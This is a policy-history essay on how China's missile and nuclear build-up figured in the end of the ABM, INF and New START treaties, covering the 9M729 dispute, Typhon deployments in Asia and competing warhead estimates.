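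Leaving the ABM Treaty legally freed the United States to plan defences that the treaty had banned. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country, later named Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from "peer, near-peer and rogue adversaries". In May he said that it would cost 175 billion dollars and be working before his term ends in January 2029. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which Article V of the treaty banned, and by the end of 2025 the Space Force had awarded its first contracts for prototypes. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, estimated in May 2025 that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost between 161 and 542 billion dollars over twenty years. The cost is high because satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment,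 and the defender has to pay for all the others as well.

The 2001 decision to withdraw did not make Golden Dome inevitable, and for more than two decades American governments kept, as a matter of policy, to a defence sized for North Korea. Bush had assured Putin that the withdrawal would not undermine Russia's security, but no new treaty limited how far the defences could grow, and Powell's promise that they were not directed at Moscow or Beijing did not bind his successors.

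## The INF Treaty: how much China counted in the American withdrawal

When the United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, its only formal ground was its accusation that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. American officials also complained that China, which was outside the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it could point only to outside states, not to a violation by its treaty partner.

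### What the treaty banned and what China built

The two parties agreed to destroy all their INF-range missiles (ground-launched, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km) within three years and never to produce, test or own one again. The Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) gives the detailed rules, some of which later mattered in the dispute over Russia's missile. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes and coasts the rest of the way, and its range under the treaty was normally the greatest distance a party had tested it to. A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, so its range was the distance it could cover before running out of fuel.

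Each side could make up to 185 routine inspections of the other's missile sites over the thirteen years to 2001. After that, the parties had only satellites and other remote monitoring, and a joint commission where they could argue about suspected breaches.

China never joined the treaty. The Pentagon's 2018 report to Congress on Chinese military power gave these estimates of its land-based missiles:

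| Class | Range (km) | Launchers | Missiles | Would the treaty have banned them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 300–1,000 | 250–300 | 1,000–1,200 | Those able to fly 500 km |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,500 or more | 100–125 | 200–300 | Yes |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000 or more | 16–30 | 16–30 | Yes |
| Ground-launched cruise | 1,500 or more | 40–55 | 200–300 | Yes |
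| Intercontinental ballistic | about 5,500 or more | 50–75 | 75–100 | No |

The classes add up to about 1,500 to 1,900 missiles. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000, and that about 95 per cent of them would violate the treaty if China were a party. Supporters of withdrawal often repeated that percentage, including John Lee, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute in Washington, in his opinion article *Trump was Right to Pull out of Arms Treaty*.

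John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, gave a much lower figure at a press conference in Moscow in October 2018. He estimated that between a third and a half of China's ballistic missiles would violate the treaty, according to the transcript in Interfax's *U.S. National Security Advisor John Bolton* (2018). The table suggests how both figures could arise. Intercontinental missiles make up about 5 per cent of the total, so Harris seems to have counted everything else as banned. But some short-range missiles fly less than 500 km and would have been legal. If none of the short-range class counted, the banned share would fall to around 30 per cent.

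The short-range missiles mostly face Taiwan, which is less than 200 km from the mainland at the nearest point. Only the other 400 to 600 or so threatened American forces further away, which is still a serious arsenal but far fewer than 2,000.

### The problem for American bases and ships

The United States would fight a war in the western Pacific largely from a few big air bases and from aircraft carriers, and Chinese missiles can reach both. Kadena Air Base, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is about 650 km from the Chinese mainland. The American island of Guam, some 3,000 km away, was once out of reach, but China's DF-26 missile, first paraded in 2015, can hit it. China also built an anti-ship missile, the DF-21D, with a range of about 1,500 km. A carrier's strike aircraft can reach targets only about 1,100 km away without refuelling, so a carrier that stays out of the missile's range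 cannot easily use them.

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute, argued in *China's Missile Forces Are Growing* that interceptors and hardened aircraft shelters might be far too expensive as the only answer to China's missiles. Long-range bombers and submarines could operate despite the missiles, but the United States has few of them, and in a war commanders would want them for many other jobs. The article proposed placing missiles on land near China as a partial solution. A witness made the same case in 2015 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and said that China's missiles were a major reason for the erosion of America's military advantage in East Asia.

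Lee thought the greater danger was that China could invade Taiwan, or enforce its claims in the East and South China Seas, and use the threat of missile strikes on American bases to deter an American response. Lee was less worried about an attack on the bases for its own sake.

The United States would not have needed as many land-based missiles as China. Such a missile on Okinawa could not shoot down a DF-21D, and Chinese launchers, which move around on trucks, would be hard to find whatever the weapon. The American missiles would be aimed mainly at ships, airfields, ports and radars. The United States had other ways to hit the targets it needed to hit, so the contrast that supporters of withdrawal liked to draw, between thousands of Chinese missiles and none on the American side, is a poor guide to its ability to do so.

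### Russia complained first

Russia objected to the missiles of states outside the treaty well before the United States emphasised them. According to the American government's account in The Moscow Times, senior Russian officials were asking as early as 2004 whether the United States would like to leave the treaty together with Russia. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, described a similar approach in 2005 by the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. The details of that conversation were unclear, and some Russian journalists suspected that Rumsfeld had started it.

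Vladimir Putin made the complaint public at a security conference in Munich in February 2007. He pointed out that the treaty was not universal and named North and South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries that now had such missiles. He did not name China, which had more of them than any of these countries and shared a border of over 4,000 km with Russia. Ivanov included China in his list, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), a foreign policy research institute. Putin may have left it out of tact towards a partner, much as Gromyko had avoided any hint of China in 1963.

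The complaint was also useful to Russia in its dispute with the United States over missile defence. The chief of Russia's general staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, linked the treaty's future to American plans for missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. Putin did much the same in October 2007, when he met the American secretaries of state and defence in Moscow. DefenceTalk's *Russia threatens to leave missile treaty* (2007) reported that he told them Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty unless it became universal, and that he asked them in the same talks to freeze the missile defence plans.

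Less than two weeks later, the two governments reaffirmed their support for the treaty at the UN General Assembly in the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (United Nations, 2007). They expressed concern that it limited "only a few States, primarily Russia and the United States", and called on all interested countries to discuss giving up INF-range missiles and destroying those they had.

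The appeal contained no draft treaty or timetable and offered nothing in exchange. The United States and Russia had already destroyed their missiles of this kind, so they had nothing further to give up. Both also had thousands of nuclear warheads, and large navies and air forces that could deliver similar missiles. China would have lost most of its missile force. Lee, who supported the American exit, explained that China relied on land-based missiles because it was relatively weak at sea and in the air, and he saw almost no chance that it would accept such terms. Pakistan and India would have lost most of their nuclear deterrents against each other.

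In February 2008 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented the outline of a global agreement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but nothing came of it. When Bush and Putin met at Sochi that April, they agreed only on a high-level dialogue between their own governments to analyse missile threats (White House, 2008). Bolton later told reporters in Moscow that every attempt since 2004 to extend the treaty to other countries had failed. The attempts were not very strenuous, and neither government seems to have offered China anything that might have persuaded it to join.

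The American government believes that Russia also tried to escape its difficulty by secretly developing a banned missile, starting work in the mid-2000s and flight tests in 2008.

### The 9M729 missile

The dispute centred on a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729 and NATO calls the SSC-8. Rose Gottemoeller, who ran arms control policy at the State Department under President Obama, said in 2015 that the Americans had confronted Russia about it in May 2013 and had been "butting heads" with it ever since. The State Department made the accusation public in 2014.

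Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a party to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land if the launcher was used only for tests. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from such a launcher. It then flew the same missile from a truck, but for less than 500 km. Each flight looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile that could fly to a banned range. Inspectors might have noticed something at the missile's bases, but inspections had ended by then.

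Russia denied all of this. In January 2019 it showed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers and journalists and said the missile's range was 480 km. It also accused the United States of cheating, mainly by placing missile defence launchers in eastern Europe that Moscow believed could fire cruise missiles. NATO's foreign ministers had backed the American finding in December 2018, and more recent evidence also supports it. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country 23 times since August, and Ukrainian officials reported that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but if the distance is right, the treaty banned the missile.

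By March 2017 Russia had begun to deploy the missile. General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, told a House committee that month that it endangered "most of our facilities in Europe", RFE/RL reported. He believed Russia had deployed it to threaten NATO.

### What American officials said about China

Trump announced the withdrawal to reporters after a campaign rally in Nevada on 20 October 2018. He began with Russia's cheating, then brought in China. *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that he found it unacceptable for the United States to keep to the agreement "if Russia's doing it and if China's doing it". He said he would build the missiles unless Russia and China both came to him and agreed that nobody should have them. A Russian return to compliance would not have met that condition by itself.

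Three days later in Moscow, Bolton called the Russian violations "a major factor" and other countries' missiles, with China first on his list, "another aspect". A reporter asked whether he would still support withdrawal if Russia complied. Bolton did not say, replying that Russia did not accept that it was violating anything, so it was hard to see how anyone could persuade it to stop. He had wanted to leave the treaty for years. According to the Congressional Research Service, he and the lawyer John Yoo argued in a 2014 article for new land-based missiles to answer both Russia and China.

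Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote after Trump's announcement that the emphasis on China was new and that Moscow had previously complained about it more. He was right about Moscow, but American officials and analysts had been discussing the problem of China for at least four years. Harris told senators in 2017 that limits on conventional land-based weapons were hindering efforts to "keep up with China". He did not ask them to abandon the treaty, because he thought limiting nuclear weapons was generally good and objected to the treaty's effect on conventional missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) regarded concern about China as widespread and long-standing in Washington, and more important to the withdrawal than either Trump's impulsiveness or Bolton's dislike of arms control.

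When the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, it cited only Russia. A state may also suspend a treaty when another party materially breaches it, and the United States suspended its obligations the same day. It could then start work that the treaty prohibited without waiting out the six-month notice period. China's missiles could not have justified the suspension. Blaming Russia also kept the support of the European allies, who disliked the withdrawal but had agreed that Russia was cheating.

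Trump mentioned China again three days later in his State of the Union address, and suggested negotiating a new agreement that included "China and others". The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and the next day the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, told reporters that he wanted to put conventional INF-range missiles in Asia, preferably within months. He had no comparable plan for Europe, which suggests that the Russian missile was not the administration's only concern.

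### Would either reason have been enough?

The years before 2013 are the closest thing to a test of whether China's missiles alone would have led the United States to withdraw. China was building missiles quickly, and the United States had not yet accused Russia of cheating. The Pentagon counted about a thousand Chinese short-range missiles in late 2007, as the American government reaffirmed its support for the treaty at the United Nations. No administration in those years tried to leave. China had few missiles that could reach Guam then, so the pressure was weaker than in 2018, and a later government might have decided that a bigger Chinese arsenal was reason enough to withdraw. But senior officers were still not recommending withdrawal in 2017.

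No comparable case exists for the Russian violation, because Russia never cheated at a time when China had no missiles of the kind the treaty banned. But the United States knew about the violation for more than five years before Trump announced the withdrawal, and it stayed in the treaty. In December 2017 his own administration adopted a plan to use sanctions, diplomacy and research on a new American missile to press Russia back into compliance. *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty* (Gray and Costlow 2018) did make the case that the violation was reason enough to leave. It acknowledged that leaving might provoke Russia and anger arms control supporters at home, but argued that letting a state break an agreement indefinitely without consequence was more dangerous, because it would weaken every other agreement.

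Under the exit test, Russia's violation reduced the value of its restraint, but not to zero. By most public estimates Russia had deployed fewer than a hundred 9M729s, and without the treaty it could build more of them and add ballistic missiles. China's arsenal increased the harm that would go unanswered if the United States stayed in the treaty. Each reason strengthened the other, so a government that doubted the value of Russia's promises needed less alarm about China to decide to leave.

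Even so, these two reasons did not make the decision unavoidable, since both had existed throughout Obama's second term and Trump's first year. The new factor in 2018 was Bolton, who joined the White House in April. The announcement followed in October. Reif thought the decision had come together quickly and showed Bolton's influence. On this evidence, the Russian violation gave the United States its legal case and allied support, while China provided much of the military motive. The United States would probably not have withdrawn in 2019 without the violation. If China had not been a concern, the administration would probably have had less reason to give up on the pressure campaign after ten months, but Bolton might have persuaded Trump to withdraw anyway.

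### Trucks, ships and host countries

Whether China justified the exit depends on how well the weapons the treaty allowed could do the job of those it banned. Lee wanted land-based missiles because soldiers can hide them, move them and fire them from almost anywhere. He mentioned an Army proposal for a missile that could fly 1,000 miles at more than five times the speed of sound, which the treaty would most likely have banned. Such weapons would force China to search for trucks across a chain of islands, whereas now it can aim at a handful of known runways.

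Land-based missiles also free scarce launch tubes at sea. An American destroyer has up to 96 tubes, which must hold both the interceptors that protect it and any cruise missiles for attacking targets on shore. Each tube loaded with a Tomahawk, the Navy's main long-range cruise missile, leaves one fewer for defence. Once the tubes are empty, the ship normally has to return to port to reload. A destroyer costs more than two billion dollars. A truck costs a small fraction of that, and its crew can reload from a nearby depot.

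Selva's testimony is the strongest evidence on the other side. At a Senate hearing on his renomination in July 2017, he said that because of where Russia had put its illegal missiles, "they don't gain any advantage in Europe". He recommended using every tool the treaty allowed to press Russia to comply, including research on new missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Can Respond to Russian Violations Without Breaking INF Treaty*. In written answers for the same hearing, he said that complying with the treaty left no military requirement unmet, since missiles for these ranges need not be on land.

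This can be reconciled with Harris's testimony of three months before. Selva was answering whether American forces could hit the targets they had to hit, while Harris was saying that the treaty made it harder to keep pace with China. Bombers, ships and submarines might have covered all the targets in 2017, at a higher cost and with less in reserve, but might not have been enough a few years later. Lee also quoted Selva, to show that Russia was a weak reason for leaving, and then argued that China was a strong one. He did not explain why air- and sea-launched missiles that were good enough against Russia would not be enough against China. The best explanation he could have given was distance. The United States has many bases and allies in Europe, while in the Pacific its aircraft and ships must cross long stretches of ocean within range of Chinese missiles.

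Selva also took the cheating seriously, warning senators that failure to enforce this treaty made all other agreements "less compelling". He advised staying in the treaty and pushing Russia harder. He said that Russia had been "mute" on how it would respond to the American complaint and that he saw no sign it would comply, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017).

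Critics also objected that the United States would have nowhere to base the new missiles. Guam is the only large American territory in the region, and a Tomahawk fired from there would fall about 1,400 km short of the Chinese coast. Cheap missiles on trucks would therefore have to be based on an ally's territory. Reif noted in November 2018 that no country had offered to host them, and the Japanese government's spokesman called the withdrawal "undesirable". When Esper spoke of placing missiles in Asia in August 2019, after the treaty ended, Australia ruled itself out, South Korea denied any discussion of the matter and the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said he would never allow it.

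Lee had expected Japan and Australia to change their minds once they considered what Chinese dominance of the region would mean. He was partly right, but it took about five years and a change of government in Manila.

### Limiting the treaty to Europe

The parties could have tried to keep the ban in Europe and lift it in Asia. Russia would have moved its 9M729s east of the Ural Mountains, and neither side would have had INF-range missiles in Europe west of the Urals. Both would have been free to deploy them against outside states. Under the exit test, this would have removed the harm from Chinese missiles while keeping most of the value of Russia's restraint, because the United States and its allies cared most about that restraint in Europe.

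At Reykjavik in 1986, the year before they signed the treaty, Reagan and Gorbachev provisionally agreed to remove the missiles from Europe while each side kept 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on American territory. Japan objected because the remaining Soviet missiles could reach it. American negotiators also worried that the Soviet Union might drive or fly its missiles back to Europe in a crisis. It is also much easier to check that a state has no missiles of a type than to check that it has exactly 100, all in the permitted places. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban.

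Those objections still applied in 2018. A missile with a range of 2,500 km could reach Warsaw from just east of the Urals, and Russia could move its launchers west in days. Japan would again have faced Russian missiles, this time with American consent. A regional treaty would have needed inspectors, and Russia was very unlikely to let them examine a missile whose range it was lying about. But Russia had been asking since 2004 for more freedom to answer its neighbours' missiles. A regional limit would have given it that freedom, and it might have accepted some transparency in return.

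Neither government proposed the idea. When a reporter asked Bolton in Moscow whether the two countries might agree on where to deploy missiles, he answered that any such decision was a long way off. The attempt to bring China into the treaty failed, but that doesn't show that the treaty could not have been adapted to China's absence.

Putin came close to proposing this himself. After the treaty ended, he promised that Russia would not deploy INF-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and in 2020 he offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO countries took reciprocal steps. NATO rejected the promise, which Russia called a moratorium, because Russia had already deployed the missile. The offer was bad, but it addressed European security separately from Asia, and the allies could have responded by demanding inspections and a date for moving the missiles.

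### American launchers in Asia

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. The launcher was of the same family as those at the missile defence site in Romania, which Russia had for years called a violation. The Pentagon replied that the site's equipment could not fire cruise missiles, but the test made that harder to argue.

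The Army then developed Typhon, a truck-drawn launcher that fires the Tomahawk, which has a range of about 1,600 km, and the shorter-range SM-6. In April 2024 it brought a Typhon battery to the Philippine island of Luzon for an exercise. The battery stayed after the exercise despite repeated Chinese protests, and in February 2026 the American and Philippine governments announced plans to send more American missile systems. In September 2025 the Army took Typhon to Iwakuni in western Japan for an exercise, and China and Russia objected. The launcher left Japan that November. The Army also took Typhon to Australia in 2025, where its crew sank a target ship.

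These deployments contradict the claim that no ally would accept the missiles, though only the Philippines has let them stay. They have also been small. A Typhon battery has four launchers with four tubes each, so it can fire sixteen missiles before reloading, and six batteries would have as many tubes as one destroyer. Until the numbers grow, Typhon's main value is that China must look for it and consider that attacking it means attacking the Philippines. The treaty would have ruled out these deployments, and no substitute at sea offers quite the same advantage.

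Some other missiles in the region did not depend on the American withdrawal. In 2025 the Marines brought an anti-ship launcher with a range of under 200 km to the Philippines, which the treaty would have allowed. Japan is fielding its own cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 km. The treaty never bound Japan, and an American government worried about China could have encouraged it to field such a missile sooner without leaving the treaty.

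### China's missiles and the end of Russia's moratorium

China's arsenal kept growing after the United States left. The Pentagon's report of December 2024 estimated 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, 1,300 medium-range ones and 400 ground-launched cruise missiles, a total of 2,200, up from 400 to 600 in the 2018 report. The number of short-range missiles fell slightly, to about 900, so China has been replacing some of its short-range missiles near Taiwan with longer-range ones.

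The American exit probably didn't cause China's build-up. In May 2019, before the treaty ended, the Pentagon put China's intermediate-range launchers at 80, up from at most 30 the year before. China was building to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance, and the treaty had never limited those. The exit has not slowed the build-up, though. Trump had suggested that the prospect of new American missiles might bring China to an agreement, but by late 2026 China had accepted no limits on its own missiles.

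In Europe, the American withdrawal removed what legal restraint the treaty still placed on Russia. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials described it as a version of the RS-26, which Russia had developed while the treaty was in force. Russia had flown the RS-26 about 5,800 km once and roughly 2,000 km in other tests. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown, so the single long flight made the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, which the treaty did not ban. The treaty had not stopped Russia from designing such a weapon, but it would have made an openly intermediate-range version illegal.

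On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. It cited American INF-range systems in Europe and Asia, including Typhon in the Philippines. Oreshnik missiles went on duty in Belarus that December. The moratorium had always been doubtful, since the 9M729 was already in service when Putin announced it, and Russia had used Oreshnik in war before the moratorium ended. The US Army had sent Typhon to the Philippines with China in mind, but Moscow cited it as a reason to deploy missiles that can reach Berlin.

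## New START: expiry in 2026 and the attempt to include China

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either side having withdrawn. The United States did not accept a Russian offer to keep the limits for another year. American officials complained about Russia's conduct, as they had when the United States left the INF Treaty, but this time they gave equal weight to China's growing arsenal and argued that any new agreement would have to include China.

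### What the treaty limited

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether or not they were deployed, according to *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Inspectors visiting a base could check whether a missile carried the number of warheads the other side had declared.

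The treaty covered only long-range weapons that were ready for use. CISAC's *What comes after New START?*, a commentary from a Stanford University research centre, points out that a warhead no longer counted once it was taken off its missile and stored. The United States has about 3,700 warheads and Russia about 4,300, excluding retired ones, so the treaty limited fewer than half of each stockpile. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so both countries could keep somewhat more than 1,550 warheads ready for use. The treaty did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has up to 2,000 and the United States about 200. It also did not cover the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Putin presented in 2018.

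### Russia's suspension and Putin's offer

The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that Russia could not open its nuclear sites to Americans while the United States and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Isachenkov, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, Associated Press, 2026). Russia stopped sending data on its forces but promised to respect the numerical limits. The American government called the suspension legally invalid.

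Without inspections or data, the State Department could not determine whether Russia was complying. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that year.

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the treaty's main limits for one more year after it expired. The arrangement would have been informal, because New START allowed only one extension and the parties had used it in 2021 (DiNanno, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). Putin did not offer to resume inspections. He also warned that American missile interceptors in space, which the Golden Dome plan includes, could undo the effort to preserve the limits.

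Trump first called the proposal a "good idea", but by 4 February the United States had still not formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). On the treaty's last day, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal six-month understanding. A news report said the two sides had agreed to act in good faith, but a few hours later Trump announced that he would not extend the treaty (Albertson, 2026, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*). He wanted his experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

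Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States did not make the same promise. When asked six days later about an informal deal, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, answered, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

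### The growth of China's stockpile

The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China", because its stockpile was large and growing fast. Two days later, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the limits were "no longer relevant in 2026", because one nuclear power was expanding its arsenal faster than any had in over half a century and another kept many weapons the treaty did not cover. According to The Washington Times (2026), he also considered it irresponsible to extend the limits while China was outside the treaty and close to reaching the same numbers.

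The estimates below cover China's whole stockpile, including warheads in storage. The 2011 figure comes from Mazza's *Why New START Had to End* (2026), the 2020 figure from an essay by Rubio quoted in Fortune (2026), and the late 2026 estimate from Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*.

| Year | Chinese warheads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 200 | Estimate |
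| 2015 | about 250 | Estimate |
| 2020 | low 200s | American government estimate |
| 2024 | more than 600 | Pentagon estimate |
| Late 2026 | about 620 | Estimate |
| 2030 | more than 1,000 | Pentagon projection |
| 2035 | 1,500 to 1,780 | Projections |

China's stockpile hardly grew during the treaty's first nine years, then roughly tripled in the next four. The figures for 2024 and 2026 differ only slightly, which could mean that growth has slowed or only that different analysts counted differently. To pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, China would have to add about 100 a year.

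Trump gave a more alarming forecast in the autumn of 2025, when he told American generals that China would be "equal" in five years. Matching the whole American stockpile of 3,700 warheads in that time would take more than 600 new warheads a year, six times China's fastest pace on record. Matching the 1,550 deployed warheads would take about 190 a year. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026), Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, assumed that Trump meant something like the lower figure and concluded that the growth rate had doubled. That is a lot to infer from one remark, though Schneider has other reasons to think the Pentagon's numbers are too low. He argues that they would be right only if China had put a single warhead on each missile designed to carry several, and were building launchers faster than missiles and missiles faster than warheads.

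Some of this may be happening. The analysis in the Hindustan Times estimates that China plans 550 land-based launchers and has about 400 weapons available for them. It also reports that China lacks the highly enriched uranium for a stockpile of 1,780 and has barely enough plutonium, but has raised its uranium enrichment by about half since the start of 2025. DiNanno exaggerated when he described China as close to the treaty's numbers, since its entire stockpile was well under half of 1,550. If the projections are right, China will be close to those numbers in about ten years.

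### The argument from two nuclear peers

During the Cold War the United States planned its nuclear forces against one opponent with a comparable arsenal. Rubio argued that it "could soon face not one, but two, nuclear peers". This concern predated the Trump administration's policy. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that American nuclear forces were insufficient to confront Russia and China together while also deterring lesser opponents such as North Korea, according to *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026), a commentary from the research organisation RAND.

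Two nuclear peers create a problem for the United States even if it could match each one separately. American planners aim many warheads at an adversary's missile silos and bases, so China's new silos add targets without removing any Russian ones. Any warheads the United States used against China could also no longer deter Russia. Schneider fears that China might attack Taiwan while Russia attacked a NATO country, whether they planned it together or one took advantage of the other's war.

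He cites a 2012 Heritage Foundation study, done before anyone had found the new Chinese silos, which estimated that the United States needed 2,700 to 3,000 deployed long-range warheads. He calculates that New START allowed about 2,200 at most, counting everything the bombers could carry. If the study was right, the treaty prohibited an adequate American force. Outsiders cannot easily check the study's estimate, because it depends on which targets a president would want to destroy and with what certainty.

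In *Three Truths About the End of New START*, Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, stressed how differently China and the United States had behaved. Since 2010 China had increased its force of intercontinental missiles by 88 per cent, while the United States had cut its own by 11 per cent. Some of the American reduction was what the treaty was meant to achieve. Williams did not want a massive build-up, but one option she listed was to buy more weapons for use within a region such as Europe or East Asia.

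New START had never limited those regional weapons. Schneider, too, wants more of them, and the Navy's planned nuclear cruise missile, due in 2034, would have been legal under the treaty. Under the exit test, regional weapons are permitted substitutes, and they suit a war over Taiwan better than more warheads on missiles in Montana. They would be much less useful against Chinese silos, so the need to target silos is the better argument for exceeding the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. But China had not yet filled many of its new silos when the treaty expired.

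### Is a cap on Russia worth more or less?

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, drew the opposite conclusion from China's growth. Two days before the treaty expired, she told a Senate committee that it would harm American security to deal with China's build-up while also facing "a rapid Russian upload campaign". Uploading means putting stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them. It is much faster than building new missiles, and Gottemoeller warned that Russia could get ahead in such a race. In the exit test, R, the value of the partner's restraint, was fixed. By her reasoning, R rises as China's arsenal grows, because each extra Russian warhead matters more to a country that already has a second opponent.

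Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, agreed that the United States should accept Putin's offer. He predicted in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) that if the United States deployed more warheads, Russia would follow and China would speed up its own programme to be sure of surviving an attack.

Whether the cap helped the United States depends partly on which country could add more warheads to its existing missiles and bombers. Schneider reports several estimates. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States could reach 3,570 deployed warheads and Russia 2,475. Pranay Vaddi, an arms control official under President Biden, puts the totals at about 3,700 and 2,800. Schneider believes that the American figure is too high and that Russia could have as many as 2,000 more than the federation's estimate. The table compares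 the results if China has 1,500 warheads in 2035, all of them usable against the United States. For Schneider's case, it assumes 3,000 American warheads, which is his estimate for missiles plus several hundred for bombers.

| Case | United States | Russia | China | Combined lead of Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the treaty's limits | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Both upload, Federation of American Scientists' estimate | 3,570 | 2,475 | 1,500 | 405 |
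| Both upload, Vaddi's estimate | 3,700 | 2,800 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Both upload, Schneider's estimate | 3,000 | 4,475 | 1,500 | 2,975 |

On the first two estimates, ending the limits narrows the combined lead. Schneider supports their expiry, but his estimate implies that the United States would fall further behind without them. His position is consistent only if Russia has already secretly added warheads to its missiles, which he thinks likely. In that case the treaty was restraining only the United States, which lost nothing when it ended. The State Department found much less than that, only that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, and without inspections nobody outside Russia can settle the matter.

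The totals also leave out timing. Uploading the American force would be cheap, at about 100 million dollars by a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate, but a country that uploads faster has an advantage until the other catches up. The two sides disagree about those facts and about how quickly China is building. They disagree more deeply about whether deterrence requires the United States to keep up with two opponents combined, and better intelligence would not resolve that dispute. Kimball thinks that a country needs only enough weapons that survive an attack to strike back, while Schneider thinks that a visible shortfall would invite an attack on an ally.

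The RAND commentary took a middle position. It expected the treaty's end to make the world less safe, mainly because the two governments would talk less and misread each other more. It did not expect an immediate arms race, because both countries were confident they could retaliate after any attack. It added that even a further extension would not have solved the problem of China.

Putin's offer was narrower than this debate because it covered only one year. China had no prospect of reaching 1,000 warheads in that year, and the United States could have spent it preparing to put more warheads on its existing missiles. Russia could have cheated, but the United States had already gone without inspections since 2020. The danger was that one unverified year would turn into several, and that Putin would use the arrangement to press for limits on Golden Dome. Those were good reasons to attach conditions,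 such as resuming inspections within six months, but weaker reasons not to answer at all. The United States still got much of what it would have gained by accepting, because Lavrov made his conditional promise anyway, though Russia can drop that promise at any time.

Mazza, an analyst of Asian security, supported expiry for a different reason. He argued that China had no reason to limit its forces while the treaty limited those of the United States and Russia, and that it could use the opportunity to narrow the gap. If the United States built more weapons, he thought, China might want to restrain it. The first claim fits the record poorly, since China's stockpile stayed almost level for most of the time the treaty was in force. The second is a forecast, and the United States had left the INF Treaty partly in the same hope, which China did not fulfill.

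### Why China refuses

On the day New START expired, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would not join disarmament talks "at the current stage" because its forces were "not at all on the same scale" as the American and Russian ones. Chinese diplomats also say that the two largest nuclear powers have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. The argument has some force, since the United States has about six times as many warheads as China, but it will weaken as China builds more. China has never publicly said how far the other two must cut before it would negotiate.

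China also had little to gain from joining. New START limited the two countries with the largest arsenals without requiring anything of China, and China urged the United States to accept Putin's offer. A treaty would have required China to reveal where its weapons were, which is riskier for a small force than for a large one. Beijing also worries about American missile defences. CISAC's commentary suggests that Trump would probably have to discuss limits on Golden Dome to interest China or Russia, but his first administration had ruled out any limit on defences against rogue states, and Golden Dome is far more ambitious than those defences.

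According to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, China refused because it wants enough nuclear weapons to deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, and it will not accept limits until it can negotiate as an equal. If so, an American offer to cut its own arsenal would not be enough to change China's position. Kimball thinks China is mainly trying to make sure its forces survive a first strike, in which case it might stop building sooner. Both motives could be at work, and the weapons China is building would serve either one.

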